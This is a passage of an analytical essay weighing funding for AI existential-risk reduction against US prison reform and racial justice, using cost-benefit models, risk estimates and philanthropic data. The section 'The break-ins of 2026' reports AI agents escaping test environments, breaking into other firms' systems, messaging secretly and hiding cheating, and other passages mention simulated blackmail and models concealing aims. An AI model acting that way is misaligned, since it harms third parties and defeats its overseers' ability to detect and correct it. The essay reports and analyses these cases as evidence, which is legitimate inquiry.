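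In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a programme costing less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. The Department of Transportation infers the value of a life from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and its lowest figure is $7 million. At that value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, which exceeds the programme's cost without counting any benefit to foreigners or future generations.

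Shulman and Thornley choose most of these inputs to be unfavourable to their own case. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a middling value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. But both cuts are judgments, and Shulman and Thornley defend the smaller one by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them.

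The result also has little bearing on AI in particular. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion would go to preventing pandemics and only $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They say the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they prevented only disasters like COVID-19. On their most cautious values, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1/700 of the risk implied by Ord's figure. That seems a small reduction, though again nobody has measured how much the spending would lower the risk.

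Passing this test is much easier than beating the best charity. At $400 billion for 181,500 lives, the programme costs $2.2 million per American saved. If everyone in the world counts, it saves five million lives at $80,000 each, which is still 27 times the cost of saving a child through the best charity. Lifland therefore objects that donors should compare existential risk with the best opportunities anywhere, not with what the American government will pay to save an American. So this is a good argument against a government that neglects AI safety while spending millions per life on roads. It doesn't show that AI should come before prison reform, since a prison programme could pass the same test.

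Shulman and Thornley still prefer cost-benefit analysis, for a political reason. They argue that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and the public would vote it out. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would remove almost as much existential risk and could survive an election.

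### What the living stand to gain

Counting only people now alive can also favour building superintelligence quickly. MacAskill anticipated this in a reply under Alexander's essay, where he said that someone who hears how powerful AI could become but doesn't care about the distant future may decide that the benefits to people like herself are worth the risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has since worked out a version of that reasoning. His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If a superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

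(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would fall to 33%. The model also averages over everyone, so it says nothing about whether a company may gamble with the lives of people who haven't agreed to it.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research lowers the danger over time. In most cases the best delay in building superintelligence is at most a few years, because 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would have saved them, a one-year delay means losing about 62 million lives, or 0.75% of the world's population. On these assumptions, safety research still looks good to someone who counts only people now alive, because it makes survival more likely without delaying superintelligence. A ban lasting decades usually doesn't look good to that person, though a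 longtermist could accept one for a small gain in safety.

### Who gives which probability

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which means making it do what people intend. He considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that can improve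 themselves, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*

Hubinger presented his figure as a personal opinion and gave no method. People in this dispute also still rely on several older estimates.

| Who | Probability | Of what, and by when | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Almost certain | Doom, if anyone builds superintelligence | Argument in a book |
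| Hubinger (2026) | Over 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years | Personal judgment |
| Carlsmith (2021) | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Judgments about the steps of an argument |
| Ord (2020) | 10% | Existential catastrophe within a century | 50% chance of human-level AI × 20% chance that it ends in catastrophe |
| Machine learning researchers (2022) | 5% (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Survey |
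| Greaves and MacAskill (2021) | 0.1% | Catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, within the century | Assumption for a calculation |

Shulman and Thornley say that their estimate is close to Ord's. Hubinger's 10% and Ord's 10% cover different periods. Ord's works out at about 1% per decade, while a risk of 10% per decade would leave humanity only a 35% chance of surviving the century. Several of the estimates also include outcomes in which AI permanently takes control but leaves people alive. A longtermist may regard these as nearly as bad as extinction, but the calculation above shouldn't count them as 8.2 billion deaths.

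None of these numbers comes from a record of past cases. Shulman and Thornley, who cite the survey, admit that answers to an earlier one changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Sceptics mostly decline to give a number. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", which could mean 1% or one in a million. If $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk, saving children becomes the better buy for a donor once the risk falls below about 4%, so a sceptic doesn't need to show that the danger is negligible.

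### Would an AI seize power?

Many arguments for a high probability begin with instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI designed to cure cancer or win at chess is more likely to succeed if it has more money and computers and nobody switches it off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that anyone has shown that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

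One reply is that AI systems may lack such scruples, because developers reward the wrong behaviour or the systems learn the wrong goal. In two of many small examples, an agent rewarded for seeing no dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head, and another that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad answers that these were mostly simple systems, and that language models understand instructions and morality far better. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

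This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can recognise the right answer, but not what an agent will do after training has rewarded it for getting results.

Thorstad's criticism is stronger against the mathematical version of the argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simple example, an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room where it can choose between two others. The scores 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. In four of them the best outcome is in the room, so most of the scorings favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, and conjecture that agents planning far ahead will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

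Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as taking over the world. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent could want it in order to help people. He then replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland contained six outcomes in the toy case and the room still had two, the best of the eight would be in Dreamland three quarters of the time. By the theorem's logic, most agents would therefore enter Dreamland and stay there. Either the danger has a very easy fix, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

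His last objection, that training does not produce values at random, is the most convincing. Somebody who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but having many harmful alternatives doesn't make his help a matter of luck. The important question is how reliably training produces good values. The theorem leaves this out, and only evidence about real systems can settle it.

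Thorstad's objections show that some well-known arguments fail to prove their conclusion, but not that the conclusion is unlikely, and he gives no probability. He also holds his opponents to a demanding standard, since the risk could be 5% even if most intelligent agents wouldn't want control over humanity. One sufficiently powerful system might be enough, if it behaved well in training and hid its aims until nobody could stop it, as Shulman and Thornley fear. His objections also concern only what AI systems would want, while Swoboda and colleagues describe another route to extinction, in which people use AI to make new pathogens or other weapons.

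### Sceptics of the numbers

Two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims by environmentalists worry about that second route in an essay that Breakthrough Journal published in November 2026. They say that they have no special knowledge of AI. They think that talk of extinction has distracted people from "catastrophic, not existential" dangers, such as AI that helps someone start a nuclear war or build a biological weapon. They criticise a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The study ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough working warheads to kill everyone, but found extinction plausible if an AI secretly manufactured powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI able to take over that much industry unnoticed couldn't build more warheads.

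The essay is right that extinction is the wrong threshold, but this helps the present-lives argument. To a longtermist, a war that leaves survivors may be far less bad than one that leaves none. But if we count only people now alive, a catastrophe that kills five billion is about 60% as bad as one that kills everybody, and it is probably more likely. The essay does challenge how to spend the money, since it favors familiar safeguards against misuse over research on controlling a superintelligence.

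They also call misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys a rule against hacking. That conclusion seems hasty, since we can blame a soldier both for obeying an order to commit a massacre and for ignoring an order to cease fire, without contradiction.

An essay in Prospect attacks the authority of the people who give the numbers. It criticises journalists for treating Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, and Hubinger as though building AI had made them experts on the end of the world. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the essay that the media believe such people too readily and put critics in a "sceptics box". The essay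 adds that the industry benefits when people believe its products are dangerously brilliant.

This is a good reason to give Hubinger's 10% less weight than its prominence suggested. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. But distrusting the people who say 10% doesn't establish whether the right figure is 1% or 0.001%. The essay also discusses whether AI is conscious, which has little bearing on the risk because, as Breakthrough points out, software can do terrible damage without being aware of anything.

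### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test in a supposedly isolated environment, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Within weeks, CBS News reports, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own systems had carried out hacks. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models escaped other firms' test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. These incidents are much better evidence than the experiments in which Anthropic's researchers watched models commit blackmail in a simulation.

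AI agents have now attacked real targets that nobody told them to attack. Robinson could reasonably say that nothing like this had happened when he compared warnings about AI to speculative fiction in 2022. According to the Breakthrough Journal essay, the agents in the Hugging Face case also communicated secretly through message boards and covered up their cheating. These incidents show that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes outside the laboratory, but they don't show that people would be unable to correct the systems. The companies discovered and disclosed the incidents, and Anthropic froze and rebuilt parts of its training infrastructure.

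They also do not show that the agents wanted power. The Breakthrough paper attributes the Hugging Face attack to how OpenAI trained and tested the models. Training had rewarded cheating whenever it went undetected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The paper says every prominent incident has involved models under test, and compares these tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. It adds that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale with reasonable safeguards.

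The explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring, because people who worry about extinction have long predicted that training would reward the wrong behaviour and that systems would carry it into new situations. The explanation also weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's good answers, since these much more capable models could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's computers was wrong. And tests of a new technology don't normally harm other companies, as this one did.

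How much the break-ins should raise someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If they are twice as likely, someone who put the risk at 1% should raise it to about 2%, and someone at 10% should raise it to about 18%. If careless testing would have led to break-ins in either world, the estimates should hardly change. The break-ins are not strong enough evidence to move a sceptic from one in a million to Hubinger's 10%.

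Such events may also affect how much good a donation can do. Coxon called them "warning shots" and, according to Attack of the Fanboy, said they had made him more hopeful about coordination because they could make agreements between American AI companies more realistic. If companies and governments respond by paying for more safety work, the danger may fall, but the next donor's $1 billion will probably remove a smaller share of the remaining danger.

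## How 80,000 Hours ranks AI above domestic injustice

Around 45% of American college graduates go into education, health or public administration, where they mostly help people in their own country. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, tries to persuade them to work on other problems. It argues that a typical person working on one of the best global health programmes does about 100 times as much good as someone working on a typical American social issue, and that work on AI risk is plausibly another 100 times better. Together, these estimates make work on AI risk plausibly 10,000 times as valuable as work on a typical American social issue. Prison reform and racial justice would presumably count as such issues, though the guide doesn't assess either separately.

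### The first hundredfold

The world's poorest 800 million people live on about $1,000 a year or less. 80,000 Hours reckons that someone on the American poverty line, with $15,650, is about 20 times richer. Wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar is worth 20 times as much to someone with a twentieth of the income. 80,000 Hours then multiplies this by five for choosing the best global health programmes instead of average ones, which gives a total factor of 100. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that $900 spent on deworming did as much good as $11,300 given to poor people in cash, a 13-fold difference, which 80,000 Hours cuts to five to be cautious.

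Health spending gives a rough check. Britain's health service and many American agencies will pay over $1 million to save a life, which is over 300 times the about $3,000 that the best charities need.

However, 80,000 Hours applies the factor of five to only one side. It compares the best global health work with typical work in a rich country, and says in a note that comparing the best with the best would give about a 20-fold difference. That figure is the better starting point for someone choosing between a malaria charity and a carefully selected prison reform group.

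Even the factor of 20 fits prison reform badly, because it comes from incomes and so suits programmes that give people money or things money can buy. Prison reform gives people years outside prison, and a year of freedom isn't obviously worth a twentieth as much because the prisoner is American. A successful campaign also changes the law for everyone it covers, so reformers don't pay for each year of freedom separately. 80,000 Hours suspects that problems which persist in America are complex and hard to solve with more resources. That may be true of poor school results, but long prison sentences come from laws that legislators wrote and could repeal, and the difficulty is persuading them to do it.

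### From global health to AI

80,000 Hours next looks for larger groups that get less help. It considers farmed animals first and then future generations, who cannot vote or buy anything. Most people would say it is wrong to leave broken glass in a forest, even if a child steps on it a hundred years later. From this example, 80,000 Hours moves to existential risks. It ranks climate change below engineered pandemics, which it considers potentially more destructive and far more neglected, and it ranks AI highest.

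80,000 Hours expects AI to matter most because AI could speed up its own development. Fewer than 10,000 people work on the most advanced systems. If AI could do their jobs, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. In the guide's example, 10 million digital workers make three ordinary years of progress in one year. Better algorithms have been tripling the number of models that the same chips can run every year, so three years of progress turns the 10 million workers into 270 million.

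80,000 Hours doubts that people could control such a workforce, because training may reward a system that tells its trainers what they want to hear as much as one that always tells the truth. Even if developers solve this problem, a dictator or company could use obedient AI to seize power. Loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics are therefore nearly tied at the top of its list. Global health and climate change are in the next group, and no domestic social issue appears in either group.

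80,000 Hours derives the second factor of 100 less precisely. If AI risk and global health were equally large problems, and AI received 1% as much money, the usual assumption about diminishing returns would make the next dollar 100 times more valuable in AI. 80,000 Hours thinks AI risk is much larger than global health but harder to reduce. Its final figure of 100 tries to balance these considerations, along with a general suspicion of very large differences.

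80,000 Hours also gives a more direct estimate. It says that if 10,000 determined people lowered the risk from AI by 1%, that would be at least as good as saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 each, perhaps 20 times what someone could save by earning money and donating it to global health. This calculation assumes that the risk falls by one percentage point, because 80 million is 1% of the world's population. But the guide's wording could also mean that the risk falls by 1% of its current level. If that level is 10%, the fall is only a tenth of a point, and each person saves a tenth as many lives (800), which is twice what the donor saves.

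80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. This is based on a September 2025 count, now a year old, of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical AI safety researchers. The number working on technical methods of control was therefore nearer 600.

### Why the list omits criminal justice reform

The guide doesn't explain why prison reform in particular ranks lower, but a member of 80,000 Hours' staff once did. A reader had asked why criminal justice reform, which Open Philanthropy was funding, was missing from 80,000 Hours' list of further global issues that might deserve more attention. The staff member cited 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb that problems mainly affecting people in countries like the United States are less likely to be the best use of one more person's time than problems affecting people elsewhere, or everyone equally. The most promising criminal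 justice reforms are specific to one country, usually the United States. Such problems tend to affect fewer people and to be less neglected, although they may still get less attention than they deserve.

The point about numbers is right, since American prisons and jails hold about 2 million people, but the point about neglect no longer holds if we compare what donors give to each cause.

| Cause and year | What the figure covers | Amount |
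|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2025 | Grants by the main philanthropic funders | about $570 million |
| AI safety, 2026 | Grants the same funders expect to make | about $1.85 billion |
| US criminal justice reform, 2021 | Philanthropic commitments | $341 million |
| US criminal justice reform, 2022 | Philanthropic commitments, incomplete | $377 million |
| US racial justice, 2023 | Foundation and corporate grants | about $1.5 billion |

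The AI figures are rough sums of 13 funders' totals in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). They count some money twice because it passes from one funder to another. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks of all kinds. Another $250 million is a guess about the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its grants in this field by November. Removing half of each of these amounts would still leave over $1.2 billion, more than twice the 2025 total. Neither year's total includes what AI companies or governments spend on safety themselves.

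The criminal justice figures come from the research group Candid, as reported in *Funding for Criminal Justice Reform* (Wolfe, 2024), and are probably too low. Candid recorded nothing from the MacArthur Foundation in 2021, but the foundation told Wolfe it had given $49 million. Revisions also change the totals. Wolfe gives $388 million for 2019, whereas *Elevating Philanthropy's Impact* (Cruz, 2023) cites $343 million, less than a tenth of 1% of American giving that year.

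The Philanthropic Initiative for Racial Equity's *Derailed* (2025) reports that racial justice work received 1% of foundation and corporate giving in 2023. It defines this as work on systemic change and on building power in communities of colour. This total overlaps with funding for criminal justice reform because some grants serve both. All funding for communities of colour came to $9.6 billion, but much of that went to schools, scholarships and services.

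So donors now appear to give several times as much to AI safety as they give to criminal justice reform, and about as much as they give to racial justice. The guide gives a different impression because its chart compares about $1 billion for AI alignment and control with $1.7 trillion of American welfare spending. That spending includes health care for the poor, and very little of it funds efforts to shorten prison sentences or challenge discrimination.

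### When low spending is a reason to give

A small budget counts in a cause's favour only if returns diminish, meaning that each extra dollar does less good than the last. If a charity hands out cash to equally poor people, the millionth dollar does as much good as the first, so it makes no difference how much others have given. Returns can also increase. A ballot campaign that wins 49% of the vote changes no law, so the money that carries it from 49% to 51% is worth more than everything spent before. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns sometimes increase, mostly inside single organisations or at very small scales, but thinks they usually diminish across a whole cause because people tend to take the best opportunities first.

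With the logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours prefers, a cause that spends *S* dollars a year does good equal to *k* × ln(*S*) plus a constant, and the next dollar does

*k* ÷ *S*

worth of good. Each doubling of spending adds about 0.69*k*. The number *k* combines how large the problem is with how readily it yields to effort. If two causes have the same *k* and one has a fifth of the other's budget, the next dollar does five times as much good in the smaller one.

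That is roughly how prison reform and AI safety now compare, with budgets rounded to $400 million and $2 billion. The other inputs are invented. If doubling the prison reform budget for a year would spare people a total of 100,000 years in prison, and a year in prison is half as bad as losing a year of healthy life, then the doubling gains 50,000 healthy years. That makes *k* about 72,000, and the next $1 million gains 180 healthy years.

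For AI, we assume that a catastrophe would kill 8.2 billion people with an average of 40 years left to live, and we ignore future generations. The result depends on how much doubling spending for a year would lower the chance of that catastrophe.

| Cause | What doubling a year's spending achieves | *k* | Healthy years from the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 2,400 |
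| AI safety | Cuts the risk by 1 in 1 million | 470,000 | 240 |
| AI safety | Cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million | 47,000 | 24 |
| Prison reform | Spares 100,000 years in prison | 72,000 | 180 |

If doubling spending on AI safety cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, it is 13 times as cost-effective as prison reform, despite AI's larger budget. That assumption is about half as optimistic as Greaves and MacAskill's, which is that $1 billion would achieve the same cut. If the cut is 1 in 10 million, prison reform is over seven times as cost-effective. The two are equal at about 1 in 1.3 million, and nobody can measure the effect of AI safety spending anywhere near that precisely.

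Differences in *k* can easily outweigh a fivefold difference in budgets. When 80,000 Hours adopted its present definition of tractability, it suggested that doubling the resources spent on a problem might reduce the damage by 10–100% if the problem is easy, but by only 1% if progress is slow, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. Its scoring table goes down to 0.01%. Taken literally, the formula makes the first dollar spent on a problem almost infinitely valuable. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that people already spend at least $1 million a year on any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

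### What neglect can hide

People sometimes avoid a problem because they have tried it or can see that it is too hard. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think they would fail. 80,000 Hours says that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for neglecting the problem. One bad reason is that they don't care about those affected. If you value some group's welfare ten times as much as the average person does, you should expect to find opportunities ten times better by your own standards.

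80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to future generations, who cannot vote. But almost every American state also stops people in prison from voting, and prisoners are seldom rich or popular. So someone who thinks society badly undervalues prisoners should also expect to find unusually good ways of helping them. People once had a different excuse for neglecting AI risk, which was that it could wait. 80,000 Hours recalls that the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That excuse is much weaker now that the systems exist.

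A crowded field may still offer good opportunities if a small group can redirect a large public budget. An advocate who improved the use of 0.01% of American welfare spending would affect $170 million a year. An advocate could also do a lot of good by restoring public money that has been cut. According to Axios' *America stares down erasure of Black history and progress* (2025), the nonprofit Onyx Impact found that officials had cut or frozen $3.4 billion in grants to historically Black colleges, public health research and Black entrepreneurs. This is more than twice what foundations and companies give to racial justice in a year, and a lawyer who got a tenth of it restored would have recovered $340 million.

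The formula can handle such leverage if one looks beyond the budget, because 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort as spending and includes everything else in tractability. Leverage doesn't particularly favour domestic causes either, since AI safety groups also hope to influence companies and governments that spend far more than they do. But how broadly a cause is defined matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, as malaria does when compared with global health. "AI alignment and control" is narrow and "American social issues" is very broad, so the comparison favours AI before anyone has looked at a particular reform.

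Politics can change how tractable a problem is faster than anyone updates a ranking. Criminal justice commitments rose from $388 million to $682 million in 2020, the year police murdered George Floyd, and fell by half the next year. In 2025, the federal government withdrew about $500 million from public safety organisations, according to the Vera Institute of Justice, which works on criminal justice reform. The institute itself lost $5 million in outstanding grants, according to The Marshall Project (2025). *Inside Job* (Mintz, 2026) describes a wider campaign by the Trump administration and its allies against charitable work on racial justice, criminal justice reform and climate change.

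These cuts made reform more neglected, which raises its score in the formula, but they probably also made reform harder. If spending and *k* both halve, the next dollar does as much good as before. The loss can also be permanent. Restoring the money won't bring back Equal Justice USA, a 20-year-old nonprofit that the Vera Institute of Justice lists among the groups lost to the cuts. A donor who had kept such a group running until politics changed might have done much more good than an average of past results would suggest. But political opportunities can disappear as well as emerge, and few donors can tell in advance which will happen. That is a good argument for keeping some money ready, but it doesn't favour prison reform over AI.

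Finally, errors compound when people multiply guesses. In 2016, 80,000 Hours' scores made AI risk over 1,000 times more promising than health in poor countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The figure in its guide is now about 100 times. Some of that change may be deliberate caution, but the order stayed the same when the figure fell tenfold, which suggests that the order is much more reliable than the number.

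Errors partly cancel. If each of three factors is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 54 (10 to the power √3), not 1,000. An error of that size would be far too small to erase an estimated 10,000-fold lead. But a cause that tops a list of noisy estimates has probably been overestimated. If true differences between causes are typically about tenfold, the usual statistical correction would keep only a quarter of the estimated lead, measured in powers of ten, reducing it from 10,000 to 10. 80,000 Hours makes a similar adjustment informally. It also notes that the largest and most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve, so the factors rarely all favour the same problem.

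### Whether AI risk is still neglected

AI safety is neglected compared with global health. In an older estimate, 80,000 Hours put global health spending at about $300 billion a year, and even $1.85 billion for AI safety is only 0.6% of that. The gap is similar with AI development, which attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But AI safety no longer looks neglected compared with the American causes that 80,000 Hours ranks below it, so its higher ranking now depends on how large the danger is and how much the work reduces it.

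If returns are logarithmic, the growth in funding from $570 million to $1.85 billion cuts the value of the next dollar by more than two thirds, unless *k* has risen to make up for it. It may have, because this summer's break-ins gave researchers real failures to study and politicians a reason to listen. But public concern was low before then. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues.

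Much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to The Next Web. An annual payout of 10% would be about $37 billion. Nobody knows how much of this would go to AI safety, but a tenth would be twice what funders expect to give in 2026. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models the inflow and projects that most of the increase will arrive in a single year. A donor who expects that has reason to doubt whether AI safety will still be short of money in 2028, though money given sooner could train people and start organisations that later donors would need.

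The shortage of people seems more serious. Manifund reports that in September Coefficient Giving called for founders to start new AI safety organisations, with potentially $200 million or more for those that grow large. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers people up to $200,000 to move into AI safety or biosecurity. Funders make offers like these when they have too few places to put their money. Small projects can still miss out, though. In one $1 million grant round this year, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but only 33 received money.

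Some parts of the field are also still very small. 80,000 Hours thinks only tens of people work directly on preventing a company or government from using AI to concentrate power. The case for its ranking is therefore stronger for someone who could do that work than for a donor choosing between a large AI safety fund and a prison reform group that has just lost its federal grant.

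## Prison reform at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly advises one couple, the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, on where to give. From 2015 to 2021 it ran a programme to reduce the number of Americans behind bars while also funding work on AI risk. It then gave up the prison programme and kept funding AI safety. This is weak evidence for the critics' fear that AI risk displaces causes like prison reform, because Open Philanthropy chose to fund malaria nets and other help for people alive today instead.

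### Why it chose prisons

According to *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014), by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), policy experts had told its staff that reform was unusually achievable. Crime was falling, state budgets were tight, and some conservatives had taken up a cause that progressives had long supported. More than two dozen states had passed reform packages since 2007. Open Philanthropy thought some other causes had higher stakes and some were more neglected, but they generally lacked this "window of opportunity". It therefore chose prison reform largely for its tractability, whereas 80,000 Hours gives American problems lower scores on that factor.

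Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn in August 2015 to run the programme. Its *Criminal Justice Reform Strategy* describes what she funded. Over 90% of American prisoners are in state facilities, so she mostly backed campaigns in states and counties rather than in Congress. She also funded efforts to change how prosecutors work, because she accepted the legal scholar John Pfaff's argument that prosecutors' growing use of felony charges explains most of the rise in imprisonment. Many grants went to groups led by former prisoners, and some to conservatives. She thought a 25% cut in one state's incarceration over ten years was about the best result to hope for.

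### The 1,000x bar

Open Philanthropy needed a way to compare a prison campaign with cash for a poor family. It counts the good done by giving a dollar to an average American as 1x. In *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (2019), it estimated average American income at about $34,000 a year and the income of people helped by GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, at about $290. Like 80,000 Hours, it assumed that doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good. Doubling one average American's income for a year would take $34,000, which could instead double the incomes of about 106 GiveDirectly recipients after 10% in overheads. Cash for the very poor therefore scores about 100x, and until 2019 a grant to help Americans had to do at least that well.

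By the end of 2018, GiveWell had found charities that it rated 5 to 15 times better than cash transfers and that could use another $290 million. Open Philanthropy concluded that the relevant bar was now closer to 1,000x.

To apply the bar to prisons, it had to put a dollar value on freedom. It valued averting a year in prison at $50,000 and a year in jail at $100,000 (jails mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences). Dividing these values by the bar gives the most that a grant could cost per year averted. Others at Open Philanthropy preferred higher values. Its researcher David Roodman (2017), in *Reasonable Doubt*, estimated society's gain at $92,000, counting savings to taxpayers as well as liberty. Cockburn suggested that emptying a jail bed for a year could be worth $250,000.

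| Value of a year behind bars averted | Highest price at 100x | Highest price at 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (Open Philanthropy, prison) | $500 | $50 |
| $92,000 (Roodman, prison or jail) | $920 | $92 |
| $100,000 (Open Philanthropy, jail) | $1,000 | $100 |
| $250,000 (Cockburn, jail) | $2,500 | $250 |

Fifty dollars is a very low price for a year of someone's freedom. At that price, the $130 million that Open Philanthropy gave over six years would have had to avert 2.6 million prison-years, which is equivalent to freeing everyone in American prisons and jails for about 15 months, or cutting the number of people held there by 10% for 13 years. But the bar isn't especially harsh on prisoners, because it is close to the price of an extra year of life for a child. If bednets save a child for $4,000 and the child lives another 60 years, each year of life costs about $67. Someone who thinks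 prison is only half as bad as death would set the price of a year of freedom even lower.

Open Philanthropy had rough estimates for 33 of its larger grants in American policy and scientific research. All reached 100x, but only eight reached 1,000x, and one malaria project accounted for more than half the money in those eight. Open Philanthropy suspected that even these estimates were too high, since staff had usually made them for grants they already wanted to recommend. In a 2020 interview quoted in a later review of the programme, Cockburn put criminal justice reform at around 250x and GiveWell's charities at about 1,000x. She thought the true figure for her programme was closer to 1,000x than she had been able to show.

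### The exit and AI

Zachary Robinson and Alexander Berger (2021) announced the end of the programme that November in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*. (This Robinson is not the Current Affairs editor.) Cockburn's team would become an independent fund called Just Impact, with about $50 million from Open Philanthropy over three and a half years. Their stated reason was that GiveWell's charities did more good per dollar than programmes for citizens of rich countries. They said future money from the same portfolio would go further towards causes such as bednets in Africa and air pollution in South Asia, but did not mention AI.

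Open Philanthropy arranged its budget so that nobody needed to compare prison reform with AI. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, explained that it divided its money into "buckets" based on different moral assumptions, including one for helping people alive today and another for the long-term future. Grants competed within a bucket, and the organisation decided each bucket's size separately. He said that if all grants were compared on a single scale, everything would depend on one unknowable number, such as how many people will ever live.

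Karnofsky made one rough comparison across the buckets. His staff had looked for a way to reduce extinction risk that could use almost unlimited money, and settled on technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly in a pandemic. They guessed that it would cost $245 trillion per extinction prevented. Karnofsky thought this was roughly as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, counting only people then alive, though he called the analysis very questionable.

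We can use that guess to make the missing comparison. Spread over the 7 billion people he mentioned, $245 trillion comes to $35,000 per life, about nine times the price of saving a life with bednets. If bednets score 1,000x, the pandemic technology scores roughly 110x, less than half of Cockburn's 250x for prison reform. So on the funder's own guesses, and ignoring future generations, a dollar for prison reform did more good than the last dollar spent on extinction risk. The comparison doesn't cover AI, and Karnofsky expected most of the money in that bucket to do better than its last dollar. Counting even a modest number of future generations would reverse the order.

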